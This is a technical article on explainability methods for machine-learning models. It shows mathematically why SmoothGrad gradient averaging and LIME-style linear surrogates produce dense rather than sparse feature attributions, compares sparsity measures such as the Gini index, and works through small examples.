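# Why smoothed saliency maps and fitted linear surrogates are rarely sparse

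## Saliency maps, smoothing and what counts as a sparse explanation

A saliency map scores how much each input feature matters to a single prediction of a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and software usually draws the scores as a heatmap over the picture. For a loan model, the features might be income, existing debt and forty other columns. People often want a short explanation, with only a handful of features that account for the decision. Two widely used methods, SmoothGrad and LIME without its feature-selection step, usually give nearly every feature some weight instead. SmoothGrad averages the model's gradients over noisy copies of the input, and LIME fits a linear model around the input.

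If a feature never affects the model's output, its derivative is zero at every input, so its average derivative is also zero. Smoothing therefore doesn't always turn a sparse model into a dense explanation. However, averaging does pick up every feature that affects the output anywhere in the neighbourhood. A dense smoothed map can come from a model that uses many features at once, or from one that uses few at a time but different ones at neighbouring inputs. Fitted linear models can also be dense because fitting to a finite sample, or with certain kinds of regularisation, can give weight to features that the model being explained ignores.

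### Why gradients look noisy

The simplest saliency map is the gradient itself. An image classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, and the map is

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

Each entry in the saliency map is the rate at which the class score changes when one pixel changes by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network computes all of them.

Drawn as pictures, these maps tend to look like static with a faint object in it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, considered two explanations. The scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision, or the derivative may fluctuate so sharply over small distances that its value at any one point means little. To support the second explanation, they took one image and tracked the derivatives with respect to a single pixel's red, green and blue values along a very short line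 through image space. The last image looked identical to the first, and the network classified every image along the line correctly, but the derivatives still changed a great deal relative to the largest entry in the gradient.

Such jumps are unsurprising in a network of ReLUs. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is piecewise linear. Its gradient is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the border between pieces.

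"Noise" is a slightly misleading word here, since backpropagation computes the derivative without measurement error and the graininess is a property of the trained function. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested this by training networks that differed only in how much the corner of the ReLU was rounded. On each of their image datasets, networks with sharper corners had gradient maps with more fine-grained detail, on average over ten random seeds. Training matters as well as architecture. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, show gradient maps made with the same explanation method for differently trained versions of ResNet50, a standard image network. The maps are noisy for the ordinarily trained version and sparse for versions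 trained adversarially, that is, on inputs altered within a small bound to raise the model's loss.

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) argues instead that the noise arises because networks fail to filter out irrelevant features on the forward pass, so those features still reach the output and receive a gradient. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method.

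The two accounts have different consequences for density. Averaging largely cancels a derivative that flips sign from one patch to the next, but a small, steady dependence on a background pixel remains after any amount of averaging. It should remain, because the model does depend on that pixel.

### The SmoothGrad procedure

SmoothGrad replaces the gradient at the input with an average over a neighbourhood. The user picks a smoothing scale $\sigma$ and a number of samples $n$, adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image $n$ times, computes the gradient map of each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

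$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a $\sigma$ of 10–20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values, and they saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still uses similar settings, with 5–20% noise and about 50 samples. The 2017 experiments used an Inception network on ImageNet photographs and a small digit classifier. With no ground truth to score against, the team chose the settings by eye, checking whether the highlights sat on the object, and did not choose them to make the maps sparse. They found that the best noise level varied from image to image.

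On the usual 0–255 scale, noise of 10–20% has a standard deviation of roughly 25 to 50 grey levels, which is visible as grain. The derivatives fluctuated along a line between two images that looked alike. SmoothGrad therefore averages over a much wider region than the one where a single pixel's derivative already fluctuated, and the features the model uses can change more across a wider region.

The sample size also matters. If a feature's derivative fluctuates around an exact average of zero, the average of 50 independent draws will typically differ from zero by about a seventh of the size of the fluctuations ($1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$), so the feature can still show up in the computed map. This cannot happen to a feature that the model never uses, because its derivative is zero in every draw.

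The literature defines SmoothGrad in two ways. The 2017 formula averages signed derivatives, while the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) averages their absolute values and then explains why the difference matters. The signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model whose output at $x$ is the original model's average output over noisy copies of $x$. The average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model, and it is denser in practice because positive and negative derivatives cannot cancel. "SmoothGrad" here means the signed average.

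A local surrogate is a simple model, here a linear one, fitted to the original model's outputs near the input. Its coefficients give a similar list of scores. LIME is the best-known method of this kind, and C-LIME is a simpler version that fits a linear model to the outputs at Gaussian perturbations of the input, using least squares without regularisation.

### Three things called sparse

"Sparse" can describe the data, the model or the explanation, and much of the trouble comes from sliding between them.

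Data are sparse, as the word is used here, when only a few features carry information about the label. (The word can also mean that most values are zero, as in a picture of a white digit on black.) A model trained on sparse data may still use the other features. For example, in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a logistic regression to detect spam from 57 numerical features of emails, first without and then with a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty made the explanations much more concentrated and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. The ordinary model had spread weight over features it barely needed, so a dense explanation of it would have been correct.

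A model is globally sparse if its output depends on the same few features at every input. It is locally sparse if its gradient has few non-zero entries at each input, though these entries may differ between inputs. For example, a model that returns the largest of its four inputs is locally sparse, because at almost every point its gradient is 1 for the largest feature and 0 for the rest. It is not globally sparse, because each feature is the largest at some inputs. At the input (0.01, 0, 0, 0) the gradient is (1, 0, 0, 0). If we add noise with $\sigma = 1$, each feature is the largest in about a quarter of the noisy copies, so SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over these copies, returns roughly (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). This average is dense because the model does depend on all four features across the neighbourhood that the noise covers, which is a hundred times wider than the gap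 between the leading feature and the others.

A deep network with few non-zero weights doesn't necessarily have sparse explanations, because its remaining weights can still connect to every pixel. Chalasani and colleagues found that a penalty on weights, which had worked well for logistic regression, barely concentrated the explanations of their image networks, while adversarial training clearly did.

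An explanation is exactly sparse if most of its scores are zero, and approximately sparse if most are small compared with a few large ones. Its support is the set of features with non-zero scores.

The claim that smoothing makes sparse models look dense usually rests on one of these confusions. Some people know that the task needs few features, assume that the model uses few, and blame the method when the map is dense. Others check the gradient at one input, find only a few non-zero entries, and treat a locally sparse model as globally sparse. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) contains a much-cited remark that can be misread in the same way, that in general "SmoothGrad and C-LIME do not provide sparse explanations". The paper's example is a linear function that is itself non-sparse. The remark follows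 from the paper's result that, for a linear model, both methods return scores proportional to the model's weights. By that result, a linear model with three non-zero weights gets an explanation with three non-zero scores.

### Measuring density

Counting the non-zero scores is the right way to measure exact sparsity, but it fails on estimated scores because it treats a score of one billionth the same as a score of one. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, call it completely inappropriate when there is noise. Counting only the scores above a threshold helps, but the result then depends on the threshold.

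Entropy avoids the cut-off. Divide each score's absolute value by the total, so that the shares $p_j$ add up to one, and compute $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$. The result is 0 when one feature has everything and $\log d$ when $d$ features share equally. (Some versions square the scores before taking shares.)

The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, has become the usual choice for saliency maps. Sort the absolute scores from smallest to largest, $c_{(1)} \le \dots \le c_{(d)}$, and compute

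$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_j c_j}\cdot\frac{d-k+\tfrac{1}{2}}{d}.$$

For the scores (1, 0, 0, 0), only the largest contributes to the sum. Its share of the total is 1 and its position factor is $\tfrac{1}{2}/4 = 0.125$, so $G = 1 - 2 \times 1 \times 0.125 = 0.75$. For four equal scores, each share is 0.25 and the position factors are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, which add up to 2, so $G = 1 - 2 \times 0.25 \times 2 = 0$.

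| Scores | Non-zero count | Entropy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001) | 4 | 0.02 | 0.747 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 1.39 | 0 |

The scores (1, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001) are as dense as four equal scores by the count of nonzero scores, but almost as sparse as a single score by the other two measures. A claim that a smoothed map "is not sparse" therefore has to specify the measure.

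The Gini index of $d$ features is at most $1 - 1/d$, which is 0.75 for four features and very nearly 1 for an image. Chalasani and colleagues give 1.0 for a single non-zero score, but their formula only approaches that value as the number of features grows. Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures, including entropies, against six properties that a measure of sparsity should have, and only the Gini index met all six. For example, multiplying every score by ten should not change the sparsity, and moving weight from a large score to a small one should lower it.

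One of the six is that extra zeros should raise the index. Data with many blank features can therefore score high before the model is changed at all, so Chalasani and colleagues compare models by the change in the index on the same data. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured plain gradient maps of ordinarily trained classifiers at 0.49 to 0.54 on three image datasets. The absolute values of random Gaussian draws would score about 0.41, so these maps were already far from sparse without smoothing.

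Judging sparsity by eye is a poor substitute for any of these numbers, because the same scores can look sparse or dense depending on the colour scale. A few pixels often have gradients far above the rest, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile before drawing the map. Without the cap, the picture may come out almost entirely black.

### Faithfulness, robustness and training stability

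A sparse explanation is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes the model. Researchers measure faithfulness in different ways, which can give conflicting results.

In one common sense, a smoothed map is faithful if it stays close to the gradient at the point, and its fidelity error is its distance from the unsmoothed map. In the largest-of-four example, the unsmoothed map is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the smoothed map is about (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The distance between them is about 0.87, while the gradient itself has length 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues use a related measure when they say that smoothing reduces faithfulness. They compare the amount of fine-grained detail in the two maps and call the difference the explanation gap.

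The other common sense is about how far the prediction falls when the highest-scoring features are removed, or whether it holds up when only those features are kept. An image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may fall for that reason alone, which makes the test less direct than it sounds. Mehrpanah and colleagues object that the result also depends on what fills the holes and on the order of removal. One response is to retrain a fresh model on the altered images and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removal. This solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it tests a different model from the one being explained.

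The two senses can rank the same maps in opposite orders. Sarpong and Commey discuss infidelity, the average squared error when an explanation is used to predict how the output changes under random shifts of the input. If the shifts are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the exact SmoothGrad average at that same $\sigma$ is the explanation with the lowest possible infidelity. A map can therefore be far from the gradient at the point and still be the best linear summary of the neighbourhood. Which sense matters to a user depends on whether they are asking about this input or inputs like it.

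Robustness is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Agarwal and colleagues define it as Lipschitz continuity, which means the distance between two explanations is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. A smaller $L$ means a more robust method. In the example, when the input moves from (0.01, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0.01, 0, 0), the gradient jumps from the first feature to the second, while the smoothed map hardly changes. Bhusal and colleagues add a variant that compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output. They found that adversarial training can improve stability against input noise while worsening stability relative to changes in the output.

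Training stability is how little the explanation of a fixed input changes when someone retrains the model on other data from the same source. Robustness does not guarantee it. If two features carry the same information, one training run may put its weight on the first and another on the second. Each model's explanations can then be perfectly robust and still contradict the other's.

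## What averaging gradients does to sparsity, worked out exactly

Averaging gradients doesn't change the saliency map of a linear model. Such a model has the form $f(x) = \theta^\top x + b$, where $\theta$ holds one weight per feature and $b$ is a constant. The gradient is $\theta$ at every input, so SmoothGrad returns $\theta$ at any smoothing scale and with any number of noisy copies, and the map is exactly as sparse as the weights.

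Logistic regression and similar models pass the linear score $z = \theta^\top x + b$ through a link function $g$, which might turn it into a probability. By the chain rule the gradient is $g'(z)\,\theta$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[g'(z + \theta^\top\varepsilon)\big]\,\theta.$$

The expectation on the right is one number that multiplies every weight alike. Zeros stay zero, and the Gini index, which ignores scale, doesn't move. For the logistic function the multiplier lies between 0 and 1/4. It is close to 0 when the model is very confident throughout the neighbourhood, which makes all the scores small but the map no denser. (A link that both rises and falls can make the multiplier exactly zero at some inputs, and then the whole map vanishes.)

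This is the proportionality result in Proposition 3 of Agarwal and colleagues. Their proof also covers models with a link function, and without one the multiplier is 1. They offer the result as a sanity check for explanation methods. Immediately after it, they remark that SmoothGrad and C-LIME are not sparse in general, meaning that averaging does not remove weights the model has. The remark gives no case where averaging adds a weight. This distinction is easy to miss in practice because ordinarily trained networks have dense gradients even before smoothing, as in the maps that Lunk and colleagues show.

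The same paper proves that SmoothGrad is linear in the model, meaning that the explanation of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their explanations. If an analyst averages ten linear models, each with non-zero weights on three features that no other model uses, the explanation of the average has thirty non-zero scores. This is correct because the averaged model uses thirty features.

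### Every feature the model uses gets a score

For nonlinear models the gradient changes from one noisy copy to the next, and the question is which features end up with a non-zero average. There is an exact answer for any $f$ that is Lipschitz with some constant $L$. Any feed-forward ReLU network with fixed weights qualifies. A Lipschitz function has a gradient at almost every point, and the gradient is never longer than $L$. The corners of a ReLU network fill no volume, so Gaussian noise lands on one with probability zero, and the exact score of feature $j$,

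$$s_j(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x+\varepsilon)\right], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

exists at every $x$, even at a corner.

We say that the model uses feature $j$ if changing that feature alone can change the output. Otherwise, the derivative with respect to feature $j$ is zero everywhere, and so is $s_j$.

If the model does use the feature, the argument relies on the signed average being the gradient of the smoothed model, $f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon)]$, as *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang et al., 2020) proves. We can swap the average and the derivative because the Lipschitz bound keeps the size of every difference quotient at or below $L$. The swap fails for models that jump, such as decision trees. For example, a step function that returns 1 for positive $x_1$ and 0 otherwise has a zero derivative everywhere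 except at the jump, where it has none. SmoothGrad therefore gives zero to its only feature, even though the smoothed step has a clear slope.

Written out as an integral, the score is

$$s_j(x) = \int \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(u)\;\frac{1}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{d/2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u-x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)du .$$

The input $x$ now appears only inside the Gaussian. The Gaussian has a power series in $x$ that converges everywhere, and its tails shrink fast enough that we can integrate the series term by term. So $s_j$ is real analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series around every point. This holds however jagged $\partial f/\partial x_j$ is.

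This analytic function can't be zero everywhere if the model uses the feature. If it were, the derivative would average to zero under a Gaussian of width $\sigma$ centred at any point. Statisticians call a family of distributions complete if a function can average to zero under every member only by being zero everywhere except on a set of zero volume. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) includes a short proof that normal distributions with a fixed covariance are complete when their means range over an open set. The derivative would therefore be zero almost everywhere, and a Lipschitz function with that property doesn't change at all in direction $j$, which contradicts the assumption that the model uses the feature.

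An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere can be zero only on a set of zero volume. *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) proves this with little more than calculus. Where the function is zero but its gradient isn't, the zeros locally form a surface with one dimension fewer than the space. Where the gradient is also zero, some higher derivative is nonzero, because otherwise the whole Taylor series would vanish. Some lower derivative is then zero at that point but has a nonzero gradient, so its zeros locally form the same kind of surface. All the zeros of the function therefore lie in countably many such surfaces, which together have zero volume.

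There are finitely many features, so the union of their exceptional sets also has zero volume. Therefore, for every $\sigma > 0$, the support of the exact smoothed map at almost every input is the set of all features that the model uses anywhere. The explanation of a globally sparse model stays sparse, but that of a model that is only locally sparse loses exact sparsity at almost every input. The same holds for C-LIME with unlimited samples, since its expected output equals that of SmoothGrad.

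This is less surprising given that an analytic function's values on any open patch determine it everywhere, as *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026) points out. Local sparsity requires a feature's score to be zero throughout one small region and non-zero in another. A smoothed score is analytic, so it can't have this pattern.

"Anywhere" in this result includes inputs that nobody would give the model, such as images with pixels darker than black, because Gaussian noise has some chance of reaching every point. "Almost every" allows exceptions. For $f(x) = x_1 + |x_2|$, the partial derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $-1$ when $x_2 < 0$ and $+1$ when $x_2 > 0$, so its smoothed score is exactly zero at $x_2 = 0$. Real data can lie on such a set, for instance when blank pixels are all coded as 0. Digital images form a finite set of points, which has zero volume, so the theorem does not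 rule out an exact zero at any particular photograph. Still, an exact zero there would take a coincidence or a symmetry of this kind.

The unlimited reach comes from the Gaussian, not from averaging itself. Wang and colleagues also study Uniform Gradient, which averages over a ball of fixed radius around the input. This method assigns exactly zero to any feature that the model uses only outside the ball.

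### How large the extra scores are

A non-zero score can be very small. How small depends on how far the input is from the region where the model starts to use the feature, and the function $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ shows it in two dimensions. At the input (1, 0) the gradient is (1, 0), because the first feature is larger. The first feature has derivative 1 in every noisy copy where it stays ahead and 0 in the others, so its smoothed score is the probability that it stays ahead. The difference between the two noise terms is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, the map is

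$$\left(\Phi\!\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt2}\Big),\; 1-\Phi\!\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt2}\Big)\right).$$

At $\sigma = 0.5$ this is about (0.92, 0.08), and at $\sigma = 1$ about (0.76, 0.24). The Gini index falls from 0.50 for the gradient to 0.42 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.26 at $\sigma = 1$. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the second score is less than one trillionth, which is too small to see on the map but still not zero. With Uniform Gradient it would be exactly zero for any radius below 0.7, the distance from (1, 0) to the diagonal where the two features tie.

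A feature that has no effect until it exceeds a threshold behaves the same way. Let $f(x) = x_1 + \max(0, x_2 - t)$ and take the input (0, 0). The smoothed score of the second feature is the probability that the noise pushes it above $t$.

| Distance to the threshold, in units of σ | Exact smoothed score | Chance that 50 noisy copies give a non-zero score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | over 99.9% |
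| 2 | 0.023 | 68% |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 6.5% |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.16% |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.001% |

The right-hand column matters because nobody computes the exact average. With 50 copies, a feature whose threshold is four or five noise widths away is nearly always zero in the computed map, even if its exact average is nonzero. At two widths, the odds of a zero are close to even, so the feature can be in the support on one run and missing from it on another run with the same image.

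The thresholds needn't line up with single features. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units computes $f(x) = \sum_i a_i \max(0, w_i^\top x + b_i)$, and its exact smoothed map has a closed form:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \sum_i a_i\, w_i\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_i^\top x + b_i}{\sigma\lVert w_i\rVert}\right).$$

The fraction inside $\Phi$ is the distance from the input to the boundary where unit $i$ switches on, in units of $\sigma$, with a minus sign if the unit is off. The ordinary gradient sums $a_i w_i$ over the units that are on. The smoothed map sums over all units, weighting each by its $\Phi$, so a unit that is off by two noise widths still contributes 2.3% of its $a_i w_i$. Suppose each unit takes input from ten pixels and no two units share any. If half the units are on, the gradient is nonzero on half of the pixels the network uses, while the smoothed map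 is nonzero on all of them. Wang and colleagues describe a similar earlier result that, for networks with one hidden layer, replacing each ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of it, gives an ordinary gradient map close to the SmoothGrad map of the original.

The formula also shows that, even for large inputs, whether the noise crosses a given flat boundary depends on its spread along one direction, not on its total length. A standard ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, three colours for each of 224 × 224 pixels. If these run from 0 to 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.15, a noisy copy typically lies about 58 units from the original, but along any one fixed direction the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.15. The number of boundaries close enough to cross does grow with the number of features.

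Smoothing spreads the gradient of a maximum much more widely when there are many features. If all $d$ inputs are equal, each is equally likely to come out largest, so each gets a score of $1/d$. Now suppose one of 1,000 features is 1 and the others are 0. The unsmoothed gradient gives the whole score to the largest feature. Its share falls to about 12% at $\sigma = 0.5$ and about 1.7% at $\sigma = 1$, which is still some seventeen times the score of each other feature. At $\sigma = 1$, the Gini index has dropped from 0.999 to about 0.02. With two features and the same $\sigma$, the largest kept 76%. Its share is much smaller with 1,000 features because the noise nearly always puts at least one of the other 999 above it.

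Each noisy copy has a single non-zero derivative, so a map computed from 50 copies has at most 50 non-zero scores, whereas the exact average has 1,000. The computed map is sparse, but which scores are non-zero depends mostly on chance. At $\sigma = 1$, there is a 43% chance that the leader isn't the largest in any of the 50 copies and so gets a score of zero.

### When smoothing concentrates a map

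In the examples so far the extra derivatives were never negative, so nothing could cancel. Derivatives that change sign have the opposite effect. Take

$$f(x) = x_1 + 0.1\sin(10\,x_2)$$

at an input with $x_2 = 0$. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $\cos(10 x_2)$, which is 1 here, so the gradient is (1, 1) and the two features look equally important. Yet moving $x_2$ can never change the output by more than 0.2 in total, while moving $x_1$ changes it without limit. The ripple is steep but shallow. Averaging the cosine over Gaussian noise multiplies it by $e^{-50\sigma^2}$:

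| σ | Smoothed map | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (gradient) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.61) | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | (1, 0.14) | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | (1, 0.011) | 0.49 |

The largest possible index for two features is 0.5, so at $\sigma = 0.3$ the map is nearly as concentrated as it can be. But neither score is zero, except at inputs such as $x_2 = \pi/20$, where the cosine is zero and remains zero after smoothing.

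Sampling error affects the computed map here too, this time by making it denser. At $\sigma = 0.3$ the derivative of the ripple varies between $-1$ and 1 from one noisy copy to the next, and the average of 50 copies is typically off by about 0.1, nine times the score it estimates. Reducing the error to the size of the score would take about 4,000 copies.

More generally, smoothing multiplies the derivative of a ripple $\sin(\omega x)$ by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) describes the gradient and the Gaussian noise together as a band-pass filter, which lets through a middle range of frequencies. The derivative amplifies fast ripples and weakens slow ones, and the noise suppresses the fastest. A ripple of a given height contributes most to the signed average when $\omega = 1/\sigma$. The exponential factor gets extremely small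 at high frequencies but never reaches zero, so smoothing can shrink a feature's influence but not erase it.

Both effects can occur in one map. Add a third feature with a threshold at 1:

$$f(x) = x_1 + 0.1\sin(10\,x_2) + \max(0,\, x_3 - 1).$$

At the origin the gradient is (1, 1, 0). With $\sigma = 0.3$ the exact smoothed map is about (1, 0.011, 0.0004). Smoothing removes the only zero, so the map is no longer sparse by the count of non-zero scores, which rises from two to three. But the Gini index rises from 0.33 to 0.66, out of a possible 0.67, so by that measure the map is almost perfectly sparse. The smoothed map is better here for finding which feature matters most, but worse for guaranteeing that the third feature played no part at this input.

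An alternative account of the method seems to deny that any smoothing takes place. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expand the gradient in a Taylor series around the input and average the terms. Odd powers of the noise average to zero, and what remains begins

$$\mathbb{E}\big[M_c(x+\varepsilon)\big] \approx M_c(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{\partial^2 M_c}{\partial x_k^2}(x) + \dots$$

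SmoothGrad is thus the plain gradient plus corrections made of higher derivatives. Seo and colleagues find no smoothing term in the series and conclude that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient, which contradicts the proof by Wang and colleagues. The disagreement goes away once the terms are added up, because their sum smooths the gradient even though no single term does. For the ripple at $x_2 = 0$, the series is $1 - 50\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(50\sigma^2)^2 - \dots$, which is the series for $e^{-50\sigma^2}$, the exact smoothing factor.

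The expansion shows where new scores come from. If $f(x) = x_2^3$, the gradient at $x_2 = 0$ is zero, but the second derivative of the gradient is 6, so the smoothed score is $3\sigma^2$. (This function isn't Lipschitz, but its gradient grows slowly enough for the average to exist.) The expansion works poorly for ReLU networks, however, because a Taylor series at one point doesn't capture a corner some distance away. At (1, 0) every higher derivative of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is zero, so the series gives (1, 0) for every $\sigma$, but the correct smoothed gradient at $\sigma = 1$ is (0.76, 0.24). Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most modern networks are only piecewise differentiable, and rely on the fact that smooth functions and networks can approximate each other.

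### Averaging absolute values or squares

The gradients in the ripple example cancel only if they keep their signs until after the averaging. Many pictures of smoothed maps show absolute values, and it is easy to take these before averaging by mistake. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet, perhaps because the sign depends on context. For example, the gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background but positive for a white ball on a dark one. Taking the absolute value of the finished average doesn't change its sparsity, because neither the support nor the Gini index depends on signs.

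Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, keep the variants apart. What they call SmoothGrad averages the signed derivatives, usually with an absolute value afterwards for display. Quadratic SmoothGrad averages the squares. Their own "scaled" version takes the absolute values of each noisy copy's gradient first, scales them so that the largest is 1, and then averages. Leaving out the scaling, the exact results for three small models are:

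| Model, input and σ | Gradient | Signed average | Average of absolute values | Average of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + 0.1\sin(10x_2)$ at $x_2=0$, σ = 0.3 | (1, 1) | (1, 0.011) | (1, 0.64) | (1, 0.50) |
| $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 0), σ = 1 | (1, 0) | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.76, 0.24) |
| $3x_1 + x_2$ anywhere, any σ | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (9, 1) |

A derivative that is $+1$ half the time and $-1$ the other half has a signed average of 0, but its absolute value and its square are 1 in every copy. Absolute values and squares can't cancel, so the ripple's score stays at 0.64 with absolute values and 0.50 with squares, however wide the noise. For the maximum, all three averages are equal because its derivatives are always 0 or 1.

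Suppose the derivatives of most background pixels in a photograph flip sign at random from one noisy copy to the next. Averaging the signed derivatives over 50 copies shrinks them about sevenfold relative to a pixel with a steady derivative, and averaging over 5,000 copies shrinks them about seventyfold. Averaging absolute values doesn't shrink them at all, so drawing more copies only gives a more precise estimate of a dense map.

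Averaging absolute values or squares also makes exact zeros rarer. A signed average can cancel to zero at exceptional inputs, as it does for $|x_2|$ at $x_2 = 0$. An average of nonnegative quantities is zero only if they are all zero, except on a set of zero volume. The exact support therefore consists of every feature the model uses, at every input rather than almost every input.

A map that is denser in this sense doesn't always have a lower Gini index. For $0.01x_1 + 0.1\sin(10x_2)$ at $\sigma = 0.3$ and $x_2 = 0$, the signed average is about (0.01, 0.011), which is nearly even, while the average of absolute values is about (0.01, 0.64), where the rippling feature $x_2$ stands out. Squaring also exaggerates contrasts by itself. For the linear model in the table, it raises the index from 0.25 to 0.40 although the weights are the same. A squared map therefore needs a square root before its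 sparsity is compared with that of a signed map.

Squaring the gradients before averaging can also change the order of the features. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* proves that the squared version can give contradictory pixel scores under different settings. A small example is $f(x) = 0.5x_1 + \max(0, x_2 - 1)$ at the origin. The first feature has a squared score of 0.25 at every smoothing scale. The second scores 0.02 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.31 at $\sigma = 2$, so it overtakes the first. With signed averages, the first feature scores 0.5 and the second stays below that at every scale.

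VarGrad, another variant, reports the variance of each derivative over the noisy copies, which is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Seo and colleagues note that its maps are particularly sparse in their examples, and they show that VarGrad depends only on higher derivatives, not on the gradient at the input. For a linear model it returns zero for every feature, including those the model relies on. For the ripple it returns (0, 0.50), so the feature that drives the output scores zero and the only nonzero score goes to the one that can barely change it. For the maximum at (1, 0) with $\sigma = 1$, it gives both features a score of 0.18.

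## What fitting a linear surrogate does to sparsity, worked out exactly

SmoothGrad needs the model's gradient, which is exactly zero for every feature the model ignores. Anyone who can query the model can fit a linear surrogate, because the fit needs only the model's outputs. But the outputs don't show which features the model used, so the fit has to separate used from unused features statistically, which it does imperfectly with a finite sample.

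### LIME and its selection step

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a five-step procedure for explaining any classifier without examining its internals.

1. Perturb the input. LIME describes a text by which of its words are present, and an image by which of its superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) are present. It makes perturbed copies by deleting words or greying out superpixels at random.
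2. Query the model on each copy and record the output.
3. Weight each copy by its proximity to the original, using $\exp(-D^2/h^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $h$ is the kernel width.
4. Select $K$ features with the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients. A large penalty sets every coefficient to zero. As the penalty falls, features enter the model, and LIME stops when it has $K$ of them.
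5. Refit the selected features by weighted least squares and report the coefficients.

Only step 4 produces zeros. The formal objective gives an infinite penalty to any surrogate with more than $K$ non-zero weights, and the lasso is a tractable approximation to that objective. Ribeiro and colleagues justify the limit on the grounds that nobody can take in hundreds of contributing features. The length of a LIME explanation is therefore a setting and doesn't show how many features the model uses.

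The current software differs from the paper. According to the documentation of the official LIME library, explanations of tables and text contain up to 10 features by default, from 5,000 perturbed samples. The code of LIME offers the lasso only as an option. For six features or fewer, the default is to add features one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit. For more than six, the library fits all features at once and keeps those with the largest product of coefficient and feature value. The final fit is a ridge regression, which is least squares plus a penalty on the squared coefficients, with the penalty constant set to 1. (Xplique, another explanation library, uses 2.)

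Both default selection methods return exactly the requested number of features whenever the input has at least that many. If a model uses three features and the user keeps the default of ten, seven of the features in the explanation have no effect on the model, and their coefficients are sampling error.

The default limit for images is 100,000 features, far more than the number of superpixels in a typical image, so the selection step removes nothing and every superpixel gets a coefficient. The displayed explanation still looks sparse because the drawing function shows only the five superpixels with the largest positive weights unless the user asks for more.

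### Why C-LIME and SmoothGrad have the same average

C-LIME drops LIME's selection step, proximity weights and binary features, and fits ordinary least squares to Gaussian copies $a$ of the input $x$. Agarwal and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, with unlimited samples, the result is the same as SmoothGrad's:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)] = \Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{cov}(a, f(a)), \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \Sigma).$$

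Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise, and the covariance on the right is a vector with one entry per feature.

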